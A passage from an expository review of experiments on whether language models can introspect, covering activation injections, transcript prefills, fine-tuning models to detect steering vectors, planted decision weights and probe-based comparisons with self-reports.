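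Post-training also affects how readily a model reports what it detects. Weakening the internal directions associated with refusing requests generally makes models report injections more often, but also adds some false positives. The researchers got a larger improvement by training a single fixed vector that is always present in the model. On 100 concepts outside its training data, the vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points without adding false positives. It helped even when they injected the concept in a later layer than the vector. They take this to mean that the vector mostly makes the model more likely to report a signal that was already there. If so, low detection rates are a poor guide to how much information a model has.

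The zero false positive rate comes from trials on which nothing unusual happened, so it needs the same caution as before. In the gaslight study, Gemma 3 27B also had no false positives on such trials, yet it reported an injection on almost half of the gaslight prompts. The obvious next experiment is to record its gates while it reads a gaslight prompt. If the text suppresses the same gates through the same carriers, then Gemma has one detector for prominent or out-of-place concepts, and its report of an injected thought is only a guess about the cause. If the gates stay active and the "yes" arises somewhere else, then the confusion comes from how the model answers the question, and the circuit may be more specific to internal edits than the model's answers suggest.

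## How far results from artificial edits carry over to ordinary self-reports

Most people who ask a model about itself want to know something like why it recommended a restaurant or how sure it is of an answer, and they ask without having edited the model's activations or transcript. Experiments in which a model reports an injected "bread" vector help them only if the same ability lets the model report states that arise without editing.

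### Why detectable edits are unusual

A model normally represents bread because of something in the text, such as a recipe. Earlier layers build the representation from those words, along with related information such as who mentioned the bread and why. An injection adds the bread component at one layer, sometimes at every token of the reply, without that earlier processing or the related information it produces. The resulting combination of activations may never occur naturally.

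Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, offer a way to make "unusual" more precise. They treat the activations at one layer and token as scattered around an average that depends on the prompt. How well an ideal detector could notice a vector v added at strength α then depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Σ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. An injection of a given size is easier to detect in a direction where they vary little. Suppose αv has a length of 2. If the activations normally have a standard deviation of 4 along that direction, the ratio of length to standard deviation is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the ratio is 4. A detector that allows 1% false positives would catch about 3% of injections in the first case and 95% in the second.

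Real activations do not follow this simplified model exactly, but it shows why success at detecting injections may not carry over to ordinary self-reports. Ordinary states lie within the usual variation, so a detector that flags unusual activations would not flag them. A language model could therefore notice almost every injection and still be unable to say which of two considerations decided its answer.

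Conversely, a mechanism that works on ordinary states might fail on an injected one because nothing like it occurred during training, so a poor detection score does not show that ordinary self-reports are worthless.

Results on naming the injected concept probably carry over to ordinary self-reports better than results on detecting the injection. To name a concept such as bread, a model has to use something about the content of its state, and it can presumably use the same thing when the concept comes from a recipe in the prompt. But naming is also the part of the task that steering can produce without any introspection.

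### What a concept vector represents

An experimenter who injects the concept "bread" into a model's activations knows exactly which numbers the software added, but can only estimate what they represent in the model.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the subtraction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's baseline consists of 152 everyday words such as "table", "lamp" and "shirt". Subtracting their average from the activations for "London" leaves whatever distinguishes London from household objects, which may include being a place and having a proper name. A model that answers "Paris" may be reporting much of what the vector contains, even though the label is wrong.

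*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a rough idea of how much of a vector the label leaves unexplained. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, and it said "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction in its activations for the "Rugby" direction, it said "Rugby". Across many categories, swapping these pure word directions brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Swapping only the word-related part of an ordinary concept vector did so in 59% of trials, and swapping the rest of the vector, which holds about 93% of its variance, did so in 5%.

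Even that 5% depended on the word directions, because the rest of the vector had no effect when the researchers kept the relevant word directions at their normal values in every layer. The rest of the vector might hold knowledge about rugby that the model can't easily put into words, or it might have little to do with rugby.

This uncertainty matters more for failures than for successes. If a model names the labelled concept out of hundreds of possibilities, the label was probably good enough, but if it names something else, either the report or the label may be wrong.

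### When a prefill is a natural state

Anyone can read the words inserted by a transcript edit, so its content is never in doubt, but the edit may still put the model in an unfamiliar state. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that when a model was prefilled with text that went against its preferences, its activations pointed towards the word "BUT". The model's reports in that condition may not resemble those it gives about replies it wrote freely.

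Some prefills are less artificial than others, however. The software draws tokens at random, so it sometimes picks a word to which the model assigned a low probability. If the model assigns "nail" a probability of 0.001 after the painting sentence, the software will draw "nail" in about one in a thousand replies. The transcript is then the same as if an experimenter had inserted the word, and so are the model's activations, because the transcript determines them.

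A prefill is unnatural only to the extent that the model is unlikely to produce the text itself. A single odd word puts the model in a state that it occasionally reaches in normal use, whereas it will practically never reach the state created by a long passage in another model's voice.

This means results from short, mildly surprising prefills should carry over to a model's own slips, while results from long harmful ones may not. No model can distinguish an inserted "nail" from one it sampled, so "detecting a prefill" can only mean judging how likely it was to have written the word. Concept injection is different because it may create activations that no transcript would produce.

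### Training models to detect injections

Developers could train models that notice injections only sometimes to notice them reliably. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did this with seven open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, in a study first published in November 2025. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small correction to the weights instead of changing all of them.

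The researchers built vectors for 500 concepts and injected them about two thirds of the way through each model, only at the last token of the prompt. In half the examples, the model had to report the injected concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept. The rest were split between random vectors and no injection. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction-following data to preserve the models' other abilities.

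They then tested the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of injections. After training, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% and correctly named 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3% and named 29.1%. None of the models reported an injection on clean trials, but the standard evaluation had only 125 clean trials, too few to confidently rule out a false positive rate of up to about 2%.

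The ability thus transferred well to new concepts, but much less consistently to new kinds of vector. The researchers built vectors in ten other ways, scaled them to the same length, and tested them on Gemma 2 9B. Cosine similarity measures how similar two vectors are in direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for unrelated ones.

| How the researchers built the vector | Similarity to the training vectors | Detected |
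|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (used in training) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to recognise a particular family of directions rather than anomalies in general. That seems right, but the training partly guaranteed it by using the random vectors as negative examples. A model that learned to report any disturbance would have got those examples wrong.

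The table also shows that "the vector for a concept" can refer to quite different directions. For example, the first principal component has little in common with the difference of averages.

#### Does training reveal an ability or create one?

There is some evidence that training builds on what was already there. In Gemma 2 9B, the disturbances caused by different concepts start out pointing in different directions and gradually rotate towards a shared one over the following layers. A simple formula predicts the disturbance at the final layer from the injected vector v:

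predicted disturbance = A v + b

Here A is a matrix and b a constant vector, both fitted on one set of concepts. On new concepts, the predicted disturbance had a cosine similarity of about 0.85 to the real one. Adding the predicted disturbance directly at the final layer made the trained model report an injection as often as a full injection did. A formula of the same kind predicted the disturbance in the original model almost as well (0.79), but adding the direction it predicted to the trained model did not trigger a report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that training redirected an existing computation towards the answer.

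Ferrara found a similar contrast. A model fine-tuned to report his kind of edit correctly classified all 100 edited and all 100 sham trials, even though the edits used directions absent from its training. Models without this fine-tuning were at chance when scored by their yes-or-no answers, as an experimenter would normally do. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, never changed its answer, but it was less confident after an edit, and its confidence separated edited trials from shams with an AUROC of 0.647. Some information about the edit therefore reached the output without fine-tuning.

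Singh and colleagues nevertheless leave trained models out of their tests, because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. The rest of the *Steering Awareness* results support that caution. If a model had a general ability to detect interference with its thinking, it might be expected to discount that interference. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this by injecting vectors that pushed models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five trained models they tested gave the targeted wrong answer more often than their untrained versions did. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase occurred because strong injections garbled the untrained models' replies, which then contained no clear wrong answer.

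Training also damaged the models so much that they are poor stand-ins for the originals. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the learned correction at 90% of its strength kept detection at 100% but raised the score only to 33.2%. Without any steering, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before.

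High detection rates after training show that the activations contain a usable signal and that developers can train the model to report it. They provide little evidence about whether a model can report its ordinary reasoning, because every transfer test in the study used an injected vector.

### Planting a trait and asking about it

Researchers can avoid both kinds of edit by fine-tuning a model to have a new trait, confirming the trait from its behaviour, and then asking the model about it. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025 with broad tendencies such as a preference for risk. Their models could describe the new tendencies even though the prompt contained no clue to them.

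Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted numerical preferences in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so that they could measure how accurate the reports were. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute received a random weight w between −100 and 100. A character always chose the option with the higher score:

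score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where each a is the option's value on one attribute, put on a common scale. With just two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 20 for ceiling height. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.2 scores −50, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.8 scores −2. Macbeth therefore takes the smaller condo, which common sense would not predict.

The training data contained 50 choices per character but never mentioned the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked.

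In fresh conversations, the researchers told the models to imagine making a choice and report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 (about 29% of the variation) and 0.50 with the weights the models actually used. Without the fine-tuning, the same models' correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports did not come from general knowledge about what people want in a condo.

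The main weakness, which Plunkett and colleagues raise themselves, is a form of causal bypassing. Training a model to choose small condos for Macbeth might also teach it that Macbeth likes small condos, and it could simply retrieve that fact when asked. Using characters makes this more plausible, since a model's knowledge of Macbeth's tastes seems similar to its knowledge of anyone else's.

A report based on a stored fact can also become wrong if later training changes the model's choices but not the fact, while a report based on the process behind those choices would stay right. *Looking Inward* found that models trained to predict their own behaviour adjusted their predictions when that behaviour changed. This is evidence against the predictions coming from a fixed self-description, although the training that changed the behaviour could also have updated the description.

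Plunkett and colleagues also trained the models on correct reports for some characters, which raised the correlations for the others to 0.74 and 0.75. Such training also improved reports about new characters whose preferences nobody had planted, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Those preferences came from the models' ordinary dispositions, so this result is closer to everyday self-reports than anything in the injection experiments.

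When the weights are not random, though, a model could report them correctly by guessing. For example, most people prefer a larger condo, and the model may share this preference. Asking a different model to guess the same weights would show how much of the improvement requires inside information. Even for the planted weights, as Singh and colleagues note, the models have an advantage only over an observer who sees a single conversation. An observer who collects enough of a model's choices can estimate the weights, as the experimenters did.

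### Comparing reports with natural activations

Researchers can also read a model's unedited activations during an ordinary conversation and check whether its self-reports match them. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, did this with eight open-weight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user.

They tracked four states, namely how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model was. To build a probe for happiness, they instructed the model to answer neutral questions as if it were happy or sad, and found the direction that separated the two sets of activations. After each turn, on a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9. Instead of drawing one digit, they averaged all ten according to the model's probabilities:

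rating = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Over the ten turns, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. Martorell and Bianchi also tested for a link within each turn, across 32 combinations of model and state. The reading before the question had a significant positive link to the rating in 13 combinations, where it explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation. A reading taken after the question, just as the model began to answer, had a significant positive link in 19 combinations and explained 13.6%.

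The rating question itself changed the state. It moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the reading by the same amount. Readings at the start of consecutive replies normally had a median correlation of 0.50, but this fell to 0.12 when one of the readings came after the rating question.

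Steering a model along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the models do seem to use this information. But the steering result alone does not establish that the ratings measure the states. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and the ratings changed little when the question was about the user's state instead of the model's.

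This is the clearest evidence that success under an edit does not necessarily carry over to ordinary self-reports. Steering sets the model's state and holds it in place while the model answers, but when someone asks a model how it has been doing, the question may already have disturbed the state they are asking about.

The main weakness is that the probes may not measure the states the model is rating. Martorell and Bianchi checked that steering along each direction changed the tone of the replies as expected, and that replies usually scored higher on a state's probe when the model was told to show that state. These checks show that the probes track how a model writes when it acts happy, for example. If the model also has a separate state that could properly be called happiness, its ratings could reflect that instead. The results also come from fairly small models, although accuracy did not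 improve with size in the range they tested.

*Verbalizable Representations* found a much closer match for a simpler report. In fourteen categories, the researchers read Sonnet 4.5's activations at the token just before it named its choice. They did this before making the edit that exchanged soccer for rugby. Candidates that ranked high in the reading also tended to rank high among the model's possible answers.

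The match is less impressive than it sounds, because each word direction is constructed to make the model more likely to say that word. The researchers acknowledge that some relationship between the readings and the model's words was therefore to be expected. A reading taken one token before "Soccer" may also capture only an impulse to say that word, which Lindsey's fourth criterion excludes.

A stricter test could build on another of their experiments, in which they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence about the crooked painting. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the strongest reading across a range of layers. Anyone could guess that answer from the instruction. But an experimenter could let the model choose a fruit, read the activations while the model copied the sentence, and only then ask which fruit it had in mind. A correct report would match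 a state from several words earlier that a reader of the transcript could only guess.

In Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, a model's rating of its own happiness may reflect how cheerful the conversation sounds. Experiments on natural activations therefore need outside observers, as experiments with edited transcripts do.

### Who can run each experiment

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment directly. The best-known positive results come from a company testing its own models, and outsiders can check them only on other models.

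This makes disagreements hard to interpret. Ferrara found no detection in models of up to 15 billion parameters, while Lindsey found some in Claude models whose size Anthropic has not published. The difference could come from the models' capabilities, their post-training, or the experiments themselves. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that introspective performance depends on the task and the intervention procedure, so a failed replication on a different model with a different procedure is weak evidence against the original result. Anthropic could help by running the outside critics' controls, such as the gaslight prompt and the three-way question, on its own models.

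Outsiders can still test some closed models by editing transcripts or, as Plunkett and colleagues did with GPT-4o, by fine-tuning. But they cannot read or change a closed model's activations, so they cannot use injections or comparisons with natural activations. The table compares the four methods.

| Method | What stays fixed | What the experimenter knows | Main rival explanation | Access required |
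|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript edit | The weights and the text before the edit | Which words someone inserted | The model infers the edit from the text, as another reader could | Permission to write in the model's turn, which some closed models allow |
| Activation edit | The weights and the transcript, until the model starts to reply | Which numbers the software added and where, but only roughly what they mean | The model reacts to any disturbance, or the edit pushes the answer directly | The weights |
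| Fine-tuned trait | The wording of the question, with no examples of the trait in the prompt | How the model behaves, which gives an estimate of the trait | Training taught the self-description along with the trait | Fine-tuning, which some companies offer for closed models |
| Natural activations | The weights and the conversation, until the experimenter asks the question | What a probe or similar instrument reads, but only roughly what it means | The model infers the answer from the conversation, or the question changes the state | The weights |
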